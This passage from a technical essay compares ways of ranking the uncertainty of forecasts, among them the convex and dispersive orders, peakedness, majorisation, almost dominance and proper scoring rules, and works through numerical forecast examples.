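where E stands for the average over the forecast. Majorisation also uses convex functions, but applies them to the probabilities. Here φ applies to the dates. It could be the squared distance from a planned date, or the number of years by which the milestone arrives ahead of a deadline (zero if it arrives later). To check the order, we need only equal means and the deadline functions. With a deadline of 2034, the milestone is early by 0.80 years on average under Middle and by 1.25 under Ends, and no other deadline reverses the comparison.

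If one forecast is more spread out than another in the convex order, its variance, standard deviation, average distance from the mean and Gini mean difference (the average distance between two independent draws) are all at least as large. The convex order doesn't guarantee this for entropy, as Ends shows, or for interval width. Suppose one forecaster gives 70% to 2045 and 15% each to 2040 and 2050, while another gives 90% to 2045 and 5% each to 2030 and 2060. The second forecast is a mean-preserving spread of the first, because we can get it by moving a third of the probability on 2040 to 2030 and the rest to 2045, and doing the same in mirror image for 2050. The second forecast has three times the variance of the first, but its 80% interval has a width of zero, while the first's is ten years wide.

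If the convex order ranks one forecast as more uncertain than another, that forecast has the larger variance, but a larger variance does not guarantee the ranking. A forecast split evenly between 2035 and 2045 has a variance of 25 squared years. One with 90% on 2040 and 5% each on 2025 and 2055 has a variance of 22.5. Someone who plans for 2040 may be unaffected by a miss of up to six years and lose only the years beyond that. Their average loss is zero under the first forecast but 0.9 years under the second, even though the second has the lower variance, so the convex order does not rank the two. Rothschild and Stiglitz prove that whenever the order does not rank two forecasts with equal means, some risk-averse people would prefer the first and others the second.

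Requiring equal means rules out most comparisons, since two people's forecasts rarely have the same mean date. One remedy is to subtract each forecast's mean before comparing them, which gives the dilation order. This order often cannot rank forecasts made over a list of periods. Forecasts A and B from the earlier sections have means of 1.75 and 2.00 periods. A's last period is 2.25 periods after its mean and B's is only 2.00 after, but B's first period is further before its mean than A's. Neither can therefore be a spread of the other, although B is more uncertain by majorisation and by all four measures in the first table. The dilation order cannot rank any two forecasts that have the same earliest and latest possible outcomes but different means.

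Rothschild and Stiglitz proved their results only for bounded quantities. The modern definition requires only finite means, which some long-tailed forecasts lack. A related order, refinement, compares calibrated forecasters rather than single forecasts.

### Peakedness

Birnbaum's peakedness replaces the mean with any centre the analyst chooses. In the general form that El Barmi and Mukerjee (2012), in *Peakedness and peakedness ordering*, use, *X* is more peaked about *a* than *Y* is about *b* if

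P(|*X* − *a*| ≤ *x*) ≥ P(|*Y* − *b*| ≤ *x*) for every *x* ≥ 0.

Birnbaum considered only forecasts symmetric about their centres. With the centre halfway between 2033 and 2034, Middle has 50% of its probability within half a year of it and 90% within a year and a half. Ends has 10% and 40% within the same distances, so Middle is more peaked.

If one forecast is more peaked than another, its average loss is no higher under any loss that never falls as the distance from the centre grows. This includes non-convex losses that the convex order doesn't cover, such as a flat penalty for every miss of more than two years. If both forecasts are symmetric about the same centre, the more peaked one is also lower in the convex order and has the narrower 80% interval.

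For symmetric densities with a single peak, peakedness and majorisation agree, because the most probable window of any length is centred on the peak. With other shapes they can differ. Di Crescenzo, Paolillo and Suárez-Llorens (2021), in *Stochastic comparisons, differential entropy and varentropy*, give two densities on the interval from −1 to 1: 1 − |*x*|, a triangle that peaks at the centre, and |*x*|, a V that is lowest there. Both have the same decreasing rearrangement, so they tie under majorisation and have the same entropy. But the triangle is more peaked, with 75% of its probability within half a unit of the centre compared with 25% for the V, and the V's variance is three times the triangle's.

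The drawback is that the analyst has to choose a centre. Forecasts A and C are incomparable around the first period, since A has more probability in that period (0.50 against 0.45) and C has more within one period of it (0.90 against 0.80). C is more peaked around the second period, since it has more probability in that period (0.45 against 0.30) and both forecasts have 0.95 within one period of it. If a plan already has a fixed date, that date is the obvious centre. Otherwise, the analyst could reasonably use the mean, the median or the most likely date, and the result may depend on that choice.

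### The dispersive order

The statisticians Peter Bickel and Erich Lehmann found an order in the 1970s that needs neither a common mean nor a centre. It compares the gaps between quantiles. Let *Q*(*u*) be the date by which a forecast gives the milestone a probability *u* of having arrived, so that *Q*(0.5) is the median. Forecast *g* is at least as dispersed as forecast *f* if

*Q*_f(*v*) − *Q*_f(*u*) ≤ *Q*_g(*v*) − *Q*_g(*u*) for all 0 < *u* < *v* < 1.

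The condition covers every pair of quantiles, so when it holds, the 80% interval, the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and every other interval between two quantiles rank the forecasts the same way. According to Eberl and colleagues, so do the standard deviation, the Gini mean difference and the entropy of the density. *Defining Dispersion* (Eberl and Klar, 2024) treats this order as the foundation of the idea of a dispersion measure.

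*Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk* (Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson, 2004) points out that the two means don't have to be equal or even exist, because moving a whole forecast earlier or later leaves its gaps unchanged. If the means do exist and we shift the forecasts until they coincide, the more dispersed forecast is a mean-preserving spread of the other in which the adjustment added to each date never decreases as the date gets later. Economists wanted this stronger condition, the paper explains, because when partial insurance reduces risk only in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense, a more cautious person may refuse a contract that a less cautious person accepts. This can't happen when the insurance makes the insured position less dispersed.

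Published percentiles can rule out a dispersive ranking but can't establish one. Suppose one forecaster gives 2029, 2032 and 2040 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and a second gives 2030, 2036 and 2043. The first forecaster's 80% interval is narrower (11 years against 13), but the gap between the 50th and 90th percentiles is wider (eight years against seven), so the dispersive order can't rank the two forecasts.

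A and B aren't ranked either. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, A's percentiles are closer together than B's in the earlier part of the range, but its 80th and 90th percentiles are 2.7 years apart, compared with 2.0 years for B.

The order is nearly useless for lists of separate outcomes. For example, it cannot rank yes-or-no forecasts of 30% and 40%, with "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. The quantiles of the 30% forecast jump from 0 to 1 at a level of 0.70, and those of the 40% forecast at 0.60. The quantiles at levels 0.65 and 0.75 therefore differ only for the 30% forecast, while those at 0.55 and 0.65 differ only for the 40% forecast. Eberl and colleagues therefore propose a weaker order for lists, based on the most probable window of each length. For forecasts with a single peak on equally spaced dates, it is the same as majorisation. Middle and Ends are incomparable under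 it, because Ends has the more probable single year (0.30 against 0.25) but Middle has the more probable pair of adjacent years (0.50 against 0.45).

### Why the dispersive order implies majorisation

The convex order and majorisation can contradict each other, as they do for Middle and Ends. The dispersive order can't contradict either of them. The proof that it can't contradict majorisation has three steps. In it, the two forecasts have densities *f* and *g*, and *f* is the less dispersed.

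1. Near the quantile *Q*_f(*u*), a small amount of probability *h* takes up about *h*/*f*(*Q*_f(*u*)) years. The gaps of *f* are never wider than those of *g*, so its density must be at least as high at every quantile, as Di Crescenzo and colleagues note: *f*(*Q*_f(*u*)) ≥ *g*(*Q*_g(*u*)) for every *u*. For exponential waiting times with means of one and two years, these heights are 1 − *u* and (1 − *u*)/2.

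2. Take a convex function φ with φ(0) = 0. The ratio φ(*y*)/*y* is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the graph at *y*. Because the graph never bends downwards, this slope never decreases as *y* grows.

3. The sum that continuous majorisation uses is an average of this ratio over the quantiles:

∫ φ(*f*(*x*)) d*x* = ∫ [φ(*f*(*x*))/*f*(*x*)] *f*(*x*) d*x* = ∫₀¹ φ(*f*(*Q*_f(*u*)))/*f*(*Q*_f(*u*)) d*u*.

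At every *u*, the height is at least as great for *f* as for *g*, so the ratio is too. The integral is therefore also at least as great for *f*. This holds for every convex φ with φ(0) = 0, so *f* meets the convex-function condition for majorising *g*.

When one forecast is more dispersed than another, continuous majorisation also ranks its density as more uncertain. *Continuous majorization in quantum phase space* (2021) states that Rényi entropies never contradict continuous majorisation, so they all rank the two forecasts the same way. Entropy, variance and interval width then give the same ranking, provided they are finite. Anyone who can establish that one forecast is more dispersed doesn't need to choose among these measures.

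Two densities that are comparable under majorisation may not be comparable in the dispersive order. A density and its mirror image always tie under majorisation, but the dispersive order can compare them only if the density is symmetric. The triangle and the V also tie under majorisation, and the dispersive order can't compare them.

### Log-normal forecasts

Forecasts of waiting times often have a log-normal shape, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a normal distribution. Two numbers describe such a forecast: the median wait *m* and the log-spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If *z* is the standard normal quantile at level *u* and *n*(*z*) the standard normal density there, then

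*Q*(*u*) = *m* exp(σ*z*) and *f*(*Q*(*u*)) = *n*(*z*) / (σ*m* exp(σ*z*)).

For two forecasts with log-spreads σ₁ < σ₂, the ratio of the heights at the same quantile is

(σ₂*m*₂ / σ₁*m*₁) exp((σ₂ − σ₁)*z*).

This ratio grows without limit towards the late quantiles and falls to zero towards the early ones, so it is above one in some places and below one in others, whatever the medians are. The dispersive order therefore never ranks two log-normal forecasts with different log-spreads.

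Suppose both medians are five years and the log-spreads are 0.5 and 1. The forecast with the log-spread of 1 has the wider 80% interval, 16.6 years against 6.9, but its 1st and 5th percentiles are closer together, 0.48 years apart against 0.63. So neither forecast has the wider gap between every pair of percentiles. This happens because a wait can't be shorter than zero, so a larger log-spread squeezes the earliest percentiles together just after the present. Majorisation does rank this pair, and rates the forecast with the log-spread of 0.5 as less uncertain. But it can't rank forecasts with log-spreads of 1 and 2, because the one with the log-spread of 2 has both a longer tail and a higher probability in its most likely six-month window, 13% against 7%.

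On a scale of years, if two forecasts have equal log-spreads, the one with the longer median wait is more dispersed. On a logarithmic reference scale, forecasts with equal log-spreads tie, and otherwise the one with the larger log-spread is always more dispersed. Di Crescenzo and colleagues call the dispersive order of the logarithms the star order. It compares ratios between quantiles instead of gaps in years.

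### Variance and long tails

A long tail can dominate the variance, because the squared distance from the mean can grow faster than the probability shrinks. In the log-normal forecast with a median of five years and a log-spread of 1, the 99th percentile is 51 years away, and the 1% of probability beyond it accounts for about half the variance. Cutting off that 1% and rescaling the rest would reduce the standard deviation from 10.8 years to under 8, but would reduce the width of the 80% interval only from 16.6 to 15.8 years.

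If a forecast's tail is long enough, its variance is infinite. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the chance of arrival per year is constant but doesn't know what it is, and gives the possible rates an exponential distribution with an average of 0.2 per year. The probability that the milestone hasn't arrived after *t* years is then 5/(5 + *t*), a rescaled version of a distribution that Di Crescenzo and colleagues use as an example. The median is five years and the 90th percentile is 45, but the mean is infinite. The stretch from 50 to 500 years adds about 11 years to the average wait, and each tenfold stretch after that adds about as much again. The convex order doesn't apply to a forecast with an infinite mean. The 80% interval (44 years) and the entropy (5.2 bits, with time in years) are still finite, and both the dispersive order and majorisation rank any two forecasts of this form by their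 medians.

A simulation can hide the problem because any finite set of simulated dates has a finite variance. For this forecast, that variance tends to keep growing as the analyst simulates more dates.

The tail and the middle can also conflict in real data. Eberl and colleagues compare counts of intestinal parasites in eels caught in the Rhine in 1999 and 2005. The standard deviation is 36 for 1999 and 9 for 2005, but the interquartile range is slightly smaller for 1999 (6.25 against 7.25). Four of the 40 eels from 1999 had at least 40 parasites each, and they largely determine that year's standard deviation. Eberl and colleagues conclude that neither sample is more variable in a general sense.

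A squared-error loss would still justify using the variance, but few planners have such a loss over long horizons, because it would make an error of 100 years a hundred times as bad as an error of 10 years.

### Matching the order to the question

| Order | Information used | Changes that leave the ranking the same | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majorisation, lists | Probabilities only | Relabelling the outcomes of either forecast | Which company will be first? How good are *k* separate guesses? |
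| Majorisation, densities | Heights of the density and the length of time at each height | Shifting, mirroring or rearranging either forecast without stretching it; a new time unit for both | How much probability fits into a given total length of readiness, in one stretch or several? |
| Convex order | Probabilities and dates; equal means | The same shift for both forecasts; mirroring both; a new time unit for both | Which forecast is worse for every loss that is convex in the date? |
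| Peakedness | Probability within each distance of a chosen centre | Shifting a forecast together with its centre; mirroring it about the centre; a new time unit for both | How far from a fixed planning date is the milestone likely to fall? |
| Dispersive order | Gaps between all pairs of quantiles | Shifting either forecast; mirroring both; a new time unit for both | Is one forecast of a date wider than another throughout? |
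| Dispersive order of logarithms | Ratios between all pairs of quantiles, measured from a starting date | Multiplying all waiting times in either forecast by a constant | Is one forecast of a waiting time wider in proportion to the wait? |

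## When neither forecast is more uncertain

Each of these orders leaves some pairs of forecasts unranked. An order that ranks few pairs would be of little use, so it matters how often pairs go unranked and what an analyst can still say about them. For majorisation, mathematicians have studied how often this happens by drawing forecasts at random.

### How often majorisation ranks a random pair

To draw a random forecast over *n* outcomes, take *n* independent exponential waiting times and divide each by their sum. Every list of probabilities is then as likely as every other. For small *n*, it is possible to calculate the share of pairs that majorisation can rank:

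| Number of outcomes | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that majorisation ranks | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| Same share if the running totals were independent | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Pairs in which one forecast is earlier throughout | 100% | 67% | 50% |

Jain, Kwan and Michelen (2024) point out in *Entangled states are typically incomparable* that each comparison of running totals is like a fair coin toss, because neither forecast is more likely to have the higher total. Majorisation requires all *n* − 1 tosses to favour the same forecast. That happens more often than it would with independent tosses, because neighbouring totals share most of their terms.

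The last row of the table uses a different order, first-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one forecast as earlier than another if it gives at least as much probability to arrival by every date. *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable* (2019) proves that the share of random pairs this order can rank is exactly two divided by the number of outcomes. So two random forecasts over four periods are less likely to be ranked by which is earlier than by which is more uncertain.

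As the number of outcomes *n* grows, the share of forecast pairs that majorisation can rank falls to zero. Cunden, Facchi and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Generic aspects of the resource theory of quantum coherence* and simulated a million pairs at each of several sizes up to 1,024 outcomes. The simulated share shrank roughly in proportion to *n* to the power −0.41, so doubling the number of outcomes cuts it by about a quarter. Jain and colleagues later proved that the share is at most a constant times (log *n*/*n*) to the power 1/16. This bound is very weak, since without the constant it is still about one half for a million outcomes.

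Physicists care about the question because majorisation determines which quantum states can be turned into which others. In 1999 Michael Nielsen conjectured that almost all pairs of large entangled states are incomparable, and Jain and colleagues proved it. The probabilities in that problem come from random matrices rather than the uniform draw used above, which changes the numbers. In *Volume of the set of LOCC-convertible quantum states*, Cunden, Facchi and colleagues (2019) fitted curves to simulation results for systems with two parts. For 100 outcomes, their fits imply that about 3% of pairs are comparable if the parts are equally large, and about 10% if one is twice as large as the other. How often majorisation fails to rank two forecasts therefore depends on which forecasts one expects to meet.

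Long random lists are also a special case, since they are nearly tied. *Relative volume of comparable pairs under semigroup majorization* (Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that as the lists get longer, the chance that any running total of one forecast falls short of the other's by more than a given percentage, such as 1%, tends slowly to zero. The two concentration curves almost coincide, and small random differences make them cross, often only near one end. In the 2020 simulations with 32 outcomes, the fraction of positions at which a given forecast led roughly followed the arcsine law, under which one of the two forecasts leads at 90% or more of the positions in about 41% of pairs.

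### Why real forecasts may be easier to rank

Most people who forecast the date of the same milestone draw a curve with one peak and a long right tail, rather than picking probabilities at random, and a few numbers describe that curve. If two densities have the same shape and differ only in position and width, the narrower one majorises the wider one. Comparing two such forecasts over sixteen periods therefore depends on one number, the width, instead of fifteen. Volodina and colleagues prove a similar result for beta distributions whose two parameters both exceed one. If two of them have the same most likely value, the one with the higher peak majorises the other.

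Majorisation can't always rank two forecasts, even when they belong to the same family. For log-normal waiting times with the same median, measured in years, it ranks any two forecasts whose log-spreads are at most 1, but no two different ones whose log-spreads are both above 1. Up to a log-spread of 1, widening the forecast lowers its peak and fattens its tail, which both indicate more uncertainty. Beyond 1, the tail keeps getting fatter but the peak rises again. At a log-spread of 1, the 90th percentile of the wait is 13 times the 10th, so this happens only when forecasters are very unsure.

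Dividing time into periods can also make two forecasts incomparable when one was less uncertain than the other. Suppose one forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year, centred on the boundary between two four-year periods. Another is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years, centred in the middle of a period. The narrower density majorises the wider one, but neither list of period probabilities majorises the other. The wider forecast puts more probability on its most likely period (68% against 50%), while the narrower one puts more on its two most likely periods combined (nearly 100% against 84%).

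All this makes it plausible that real forecasts are comparable more often than random ones, but it doesn't give a percentage. Small revisions are probably the hardest case. If a forecaster revises a forecast without changing its Shannon entropy, the new version is either a relabelling of the old one or incomparable with it, because any transfer that does more than relabel raises the entropy. Hu (2018), in *Characterizing Incomparability in Quantum Information*, extends this to other entropies and shows that no catalyst can make such a pair comparable. For densities, Upadhyaya and colleagues prove, under a smoothness condition, that two forecasts with the same integral of the squared height either tie or are incomparable.

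### Describing an incomparable pair

The first thing to report is where the curves cross. A is higher at the first running total (0.50 against 0.45), C is higher at the second (0.90 against 0.80), and they tie at the third. Hu calls the number of such reversals the inversion rank. A and C have one reversal, while D and E, the pair that an unrelated coin made comparable, have two. If two forecasts give different probabilities to their most likely outcomes and to their least likely outcomes, an odd number of reversals rules out a catalyst. This is because the forecast with the higher largest probability then also has the higher smallest probability, and multiplying by the probabilities of a coin or a die preserves both facts.

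The crossing also shows which measures favour which forecast. Suppose a measure of sharpness is a weighted average of the running totals, like Syrjänen's score but with weights *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ that need not be equal. A's score minus C's is then

0.05*v*₁ − 0.10*v*₂.

So C is the less uncertain forecast unless the first total counts more than twice as much as the second. In the guessing game, A is the better forecast to have only if the host is more than twice as likely to allow one guess as to allow two.

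An analyst can also ask how much probability would have to move to make the two forecasts comparable. Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues describe a relaxed order, *s*-dominance, in which one forecast's running totals may fall short of the other's by up to *s*. The smallest *s* that satisfies this is also the least probability that must move. Moving *s* from the least likely outcomes to the most likely one raises every running total by *s*, capped at one, and moving less can't close the largest gap. C's running totals fall short of A's by at most 0.05, and A's fall short of C's by at most 0.10. Moving five percentage points from C's second period to its first would therefore be enough for C to majorise A.

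That is a small change. If both forecasters had rounded their probabilities to the nearest 5%, the original values behind 0.50 and 0.45 could both have been close to 0.475, and the reversal might come from rounding alone. A gap of 0.20 would be much harder to attribute to rounding.

Hu also measures the distance in other ways. One is the least entropy that must be added to either forecast before the other majorises it, which is 0.03 bits for A and C. Another scales down every probability except the largest and adds the difference to the most likely outcome. Scaling C's down by 9% is enough for C to majorise A. Like *s*-dominance, both measures show that the pair is close to a ranking in which C is less uncertain.

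For densities, it can help to compare only the most likely part of the probability. Majorisation could not rank the exponential forecast with a mean wait of five years against the normal forecast with a standard deviation of three years. Their curves cross at a length of about 6.8 years, where each forecast holds about 74% of its probability. The exponential forecast is therefore less uncertain about its most likely 74%, and a planner who can stay ready for at most six years needs no further comparison. The analyst should base the limit on the planner's budget or on doubts about the tails, and should fix it in advance, because someone who finds the crossing first can set the limit just below it and get a verdict for any pair whose curves differ from the start.

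### Almost dominance and its threshold

Economists often find that two Lorenz curves cross only slightly. In 2002 Leshno and Levy proposed ignoring small violations of stochastic dominance, and Zheng (2018) applied the idea to Lorenz curves. Song and Sun (2023), in *Almost Dominance*, define the violation as a share of the area between the two curves. In terms of concentration curves, the coefficient for "*p* almost majorises *q*" is

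ε = area where *p*'s curve is below *q*'s / total area between the curves.

The coefficient is 0 if *p* majorises *q*. One forecast almost majorises another if the coefficient is no larger than a threshold below one half. If we join the running totals of A and C with straight lines, the curves cross a third of the way from the first position to the second. The area between them is 0.033 where A's curve is higher and 0.083 where C's is higher. The coefficient for C is the first area divided by the total, 0.033/0.117, or 0.29. C therefore almost majorises A with a threshold of 0.3, but the pair has no ranking with a threshold of 0.25.

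Song and Sun report a result by Zheng that shows what such a threshold means. One distribution almost dominates another at level ε exactly when all the Gini-type measures in a certain family rank the two in the same order. These measures are weighted areas, and the family contains those whose largest weight is at most 1/ε − 1 times their smallest. For A and C that factor is 2.5, so every measure whose largest weight is at most 2.5 times its smallest ranks C as less uncertain.

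Almost dominance is therefore still a partial order, but it requires fewer measures to agree. At a threshold of zero, the weights can be arbitrarily unequal, and as the threshold approaches one half, only the measure with equal weights remains. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) describes a similar range for dominance between uncertain quantities, from strict dominance to a comparison of a single expected value. The choice of threshold determines how close the comparison comes to using a single measure, and the definition gives no reason to prefer 0.05 to 0.20.

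The coefficient also depends on the scale. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) points out that strict dominance survives any increasing transformation of the axis, while Leshno and Levy's ratio generally changes unless the transformation is linear. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% probability to 2 years from now and 50% to 20 years, and another gives 50% each to 3 and 16 years. The second forecast is later by 1 year in the early half, and the first is later by 4 years in the late half, so the violation ratio for calling the first one later is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. If time from now is measured in doublings instead, the gaps are 0.58 and 0.32, and the same ratio is 0.65. With a threshold of 0.4, the first forecast would count as almost later in years but almost earlier in doublings.

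Reporting the coefficient is safer than choosing a threshold. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) treats the coefficient's smallest workable value, the minimum violation ratio, as a measure of how far two distributions are from strict dominance. Readers who see "0.29" instead of only "almost less uncertain" can judge whether that is close enough.

### The upper and lower bounds of a pair

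Two incomparable forecasts still have a lower bound and an upper bound in the order. The lower bound is the least uncertain forecast that both majorise, and the upper bound is the most uncertain forecast that majorises both. *Majorization precursors to supermodularity and subadditivity on the majorization lattice* credits Cicalese and Vaccaro with showing that every pair has both bounds, and *Extremal elements of a sublattice of the majorization lattice and approximate majorization* (2020) notes that any larger collection of forecasts has them too.

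To find the lower bound, take the smaller running total at each position and then the differences between successive totals. For the upper bound, start with the larger totals:

| | Running totals | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.80, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 |
| C | 0.45, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Lower bound | 0.45, 0.80, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 |
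| Upper bound | 0.50, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 |

For any Schur-concave measure, the values for A and C lie between those for the two bounds. For example, Shannon entropy is 1.46 bits for the upper bound and 1.68 bits for the lower bound. B's running totals are below the lower bound's at every position before the last, so a single comparison shows that B is more uncertain than both A and C.

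The recipe for the upper bound needs one more step for some pairs. A concentration curve must be concave, meaning that its slope never increases, because the probabilities are added from largest to smallest. Taking the larger of two concave curves at each position may not give a concave curve, although taking the smaller always does. For example, for the forecasts (0.60, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.20, 0.05), the larger running totals are 0.60, 0.75, 0.95 and 1.00. The differences between them are 0.60, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05, so the slope increases after the second position and the curve has a dent there. The upper bound is the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never runs below the dented one. It replaces the dent with a straight line, which raises the second total to 0.775 and gives the probabilities 0.60, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.05. Sorting the differences instead gives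 (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05), which majorises both forecasts but is more concentrated than necessary. The dent can't occur with three outcomes or fewer.

Volodina and colleagues use the plain maximum as their upper bound. They correctly say that it is a valid cumulative distribution, but if it has a dent, it isn't the concentration curve of any forecast. This error doesn't change the result of their heating study, where they took the maximum over the three scenarios for each option and found that the heat pump's curve was the highest, because if one plain maximum is at least as high as another everywhere, their concave envelopes have the same order. But plain maxima can cross even when their envelopes don't, so an analyst who uses plain maxima may miss a ranking.

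The heating study treats the maximum as an optimistic view of uncertainty and the minimum as a pessimistic one. Neither has to be a forecast anyone would make. The periods have the same order of likelihood in A and C, so we can read the lower bound as 45% for 2027–2030, 35% for the next period, and so on. With the soon-or-late version of C, the lower bound has the same four probabilities, but there is no natural way to assign them to periods. Volodina and colleagues give the example of two bettors who rank the horses in a race differently, so the combined odds may describe only a hypothetical race.

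### Curves that cross by chance

When the probabilities are estimated from simulations, the estimated curves can cross even if the true ones don't. Suppose forecasts A and B each have 100 simulated arrival dates. A majorises B, but A's true third running total is only 0.05 higher than B's, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.037. By a normal approximation, B's estimate is higher about 9% of the time at that position alone. With 1,000 dates per forecast, B's estimate is almost never higher there.

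Sorting adds a bias because outcomes that came up unusually often by chance in the simulation move to the front. If a forecast spreads its probability evenly over 20 periods and an analyst draws 100 dates, the fullest period typically holds about 9% of them instead of 5%. A forecast with few simulated dates therefore looks less uncertain than it is, and comparing it with one that has many can create a false ranking or hide a real one. Drawing the same number of dates from both forecasts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the bias is larger for flatter forecasts.

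Economists have developed tests of Lorenz dominance since the 1980s. A test that starts by assuming that *p* dominates *q* will usually not reject that assumption when the sample is small, so the result is only weak support for a ranking. A test that starts by assuming that *p* does not dominate *q* can reject that assumption only if there is clear evidence of dominance at every position, which is impossible when there is a tie, such as the one between A and C at the third position.

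Song and Sun put a confidence interval around the almost-dominance coefficient instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The usual bootstrap, which redraws the data many times and recalculates the result, can fail here because the coefficient counts only the positive part of the gap between the curves, so it responds abruptly where the curves touch. They use Fang and Santos's modified bootstrap, which allows for this. When they studied inequality in the United Kingdom, using a related order that also accounts for average income, they found small coefficients with narrow intervals.

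Their method has to be adapted for forecasts. An income survey records each household's income, but with a simulated forecast the analyst has to estimate the probabilities or density heights before sorting them. A bootstrap for forecasts should therefore repeat the whole procedure, including the binning or smoothing and the sorting.

The position of a crossing can be uncertain too. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) describes a way to estimate where the distribution functions of two groups of patients cross, and notes that the method fails if the densities are equal at that point. The same problem arises with concentration curves. If two curves are almost parallel where they cross, a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way.

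Small errors affect a coefficient less drastically than a strict ranking. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* gives a formula that limits their effect on stochastic dominance. It applies when one quantity dominates another at threshold γ and their expected values differ by *g*. If the estimate of the dominating quantity is off by a transport distance of at most *e*, where *e* is no larger than *g*, dominance still holds at the threshold γ + (1 − γ)*e*/*g*. For example, with γ = 0.10, a difference of two years and an error of 0.2 years, the threshold rises to 0.19. When the expected values are close together, even a small error can raise the threshold to nearly 1, so the formula guarantees little.

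### Is silence any use to a decision maker?

A planner or editor who asks whether uncertainty has risen may see "neither" as a refusal to answer. The objection is stronger if the analyst then uses entropy to decide incomparable pairs. Entropy never contradicts majorisation, so this analyst reaches the same verdicts as one who used entropy from the start, and the partial order seems to add work without changing any result.

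Reporting the crossing shows the reader that the ranking depends on the choice of measure, which entropy alone doesn't reveal. It also turns a vague question about uncertainty into a specific one. For A and C, the question is whether a single guess matters more than twice as much as a pair of guesses. A planner with the money to prepare for only one period can answer that without knowing what entropy is.

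This reply is most convincing when the curves cross once and the people who will use the forecast are known. With four or five crossings, one judgement isn't enough to rank the forecasts, and the coefficient or the bounds may be the most an analyst can usefully report. If a planner can write down the loss from every action under every outcome, they should calculate the expected losses and don't need to rank the forecasts by uncertainty. Forecasters who publish for many readers can't do that, because each reader has different losses. They help readers more by describing a forecast as "less uncertain if you have one guess, more uncertain if you have two" than by reporting a difference of 0.18 bits.

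## Whether a less uncertain forecast is a better one

None of the orders so far depends on the outcome, so a forecaster can rank as the least uncertain by exaggerating their confidence. A forecast that puts 100% on one period majorises every other forecast for that milestone, even if the milestone arrives in a different period.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery advise forecasters to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, which guards against this by putting calibration first. But calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose a panel asks whether AI systems will reach various benchmark scores by the end of the year, and half of the answers turn out to be yes. A forecaster who says 50% every time is calibrated, but these forecasts don't help anyone tell which scores to expect.

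*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) uses an example from earlier work in which a sharper forecast is less accurate than a less sharp one. Each outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that varies from case to case. These means are drawn from a standard normal distribution. A "perfect" forecaster knows the mean each time. A "climatological" forecaster always gives the long-run distribution, which has a mean of zero and a variance of 2. A "sign-reversed" forecaster knows the mean but gets its sign wrong. The sign-reversed forecasts are exactly as sharp as the perfect ones and majorise the climatological ones, but their mean squared error is 5, compared with 1 for the perfect forecasts and 2 for the climatological ones.

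### Proper scoring rules and their entropies

A scoring rule sets a penalty for a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters can't expect to gain by stating anything other than what they believe. In symbols, for a forecaster who believes *G*,

E_G[S(*G*, *Y*)] ≤ E_G[S(*F*, *Y*)] for every alternative forecast *F*.

Some reasonable-looking penalties reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty for a yes-or-no forecast is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster who believes the chance of yes is 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, which is proper. The same forecaster then expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

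These are three proper rules for a stated probability *p* of "yes":

| Rule | Penalty if yes | Penalty if no | Expected penalty if *p* is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − *p*)² | *p*² | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| Logarithmic | log₂(1/*p*) | log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) | Shannon entropy |
| Elementary, with threshold θ | 1 − θ if *p* ≤ θ, otherwise 0 | θ if *p* > θ, otherwise 0 | the smaller of θ(1 − *p*) and (1 − θ)*p* |

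The last column is the rule's entropy, the smallest expected loss, as in the decision problems discussed earlier. Each proper rule has its own, and it is always concave. The construction also works backwards. Take any smooth concave curve *H*(*p*) that is zero at both ends and draw its tangent at the stated probability. The tangent's height at 1 is the penalty if the answer is yes, and its height at 0 is the penalty if the answer is no:

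S(*p*, yes) = *H*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*H*′(*p*) and S(*p*, no) = *H*(*p*) − *p* *H*′(*p*).

A forecaster who believes *q* but states *p* has an expected loss equal to the height at *q* of the tangent to *H* at *p*. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so this loss is at least *H*(*q*), the expected loss from stating *q*. Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore amounts to choosing an entropy, and that choice is as open as it was for single forecasts.

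A score also depends on calibration. If events to which a forecaster gives probability *p* happen with frequency *q*, the average Brier score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The second term penalizes miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster says 95% about events that happen 70% of the time. The average score is 0.21 + 0.0625, or about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. As Syrjänen notes, a proper score combines calibration and sharpness in one number, so analysts have to look at them separately to find out which is causing a poor score.

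### Refinement

In 1983 Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg proposed a partial order for calibrated forecasters that doesn't require choosing a score. Suppose two calibrated forecasters, Steady and Split, answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out to be yes. Steady gives every question a 50% chance of yes, while Split gives half of them a 20% chance and the rest an 80% chance.

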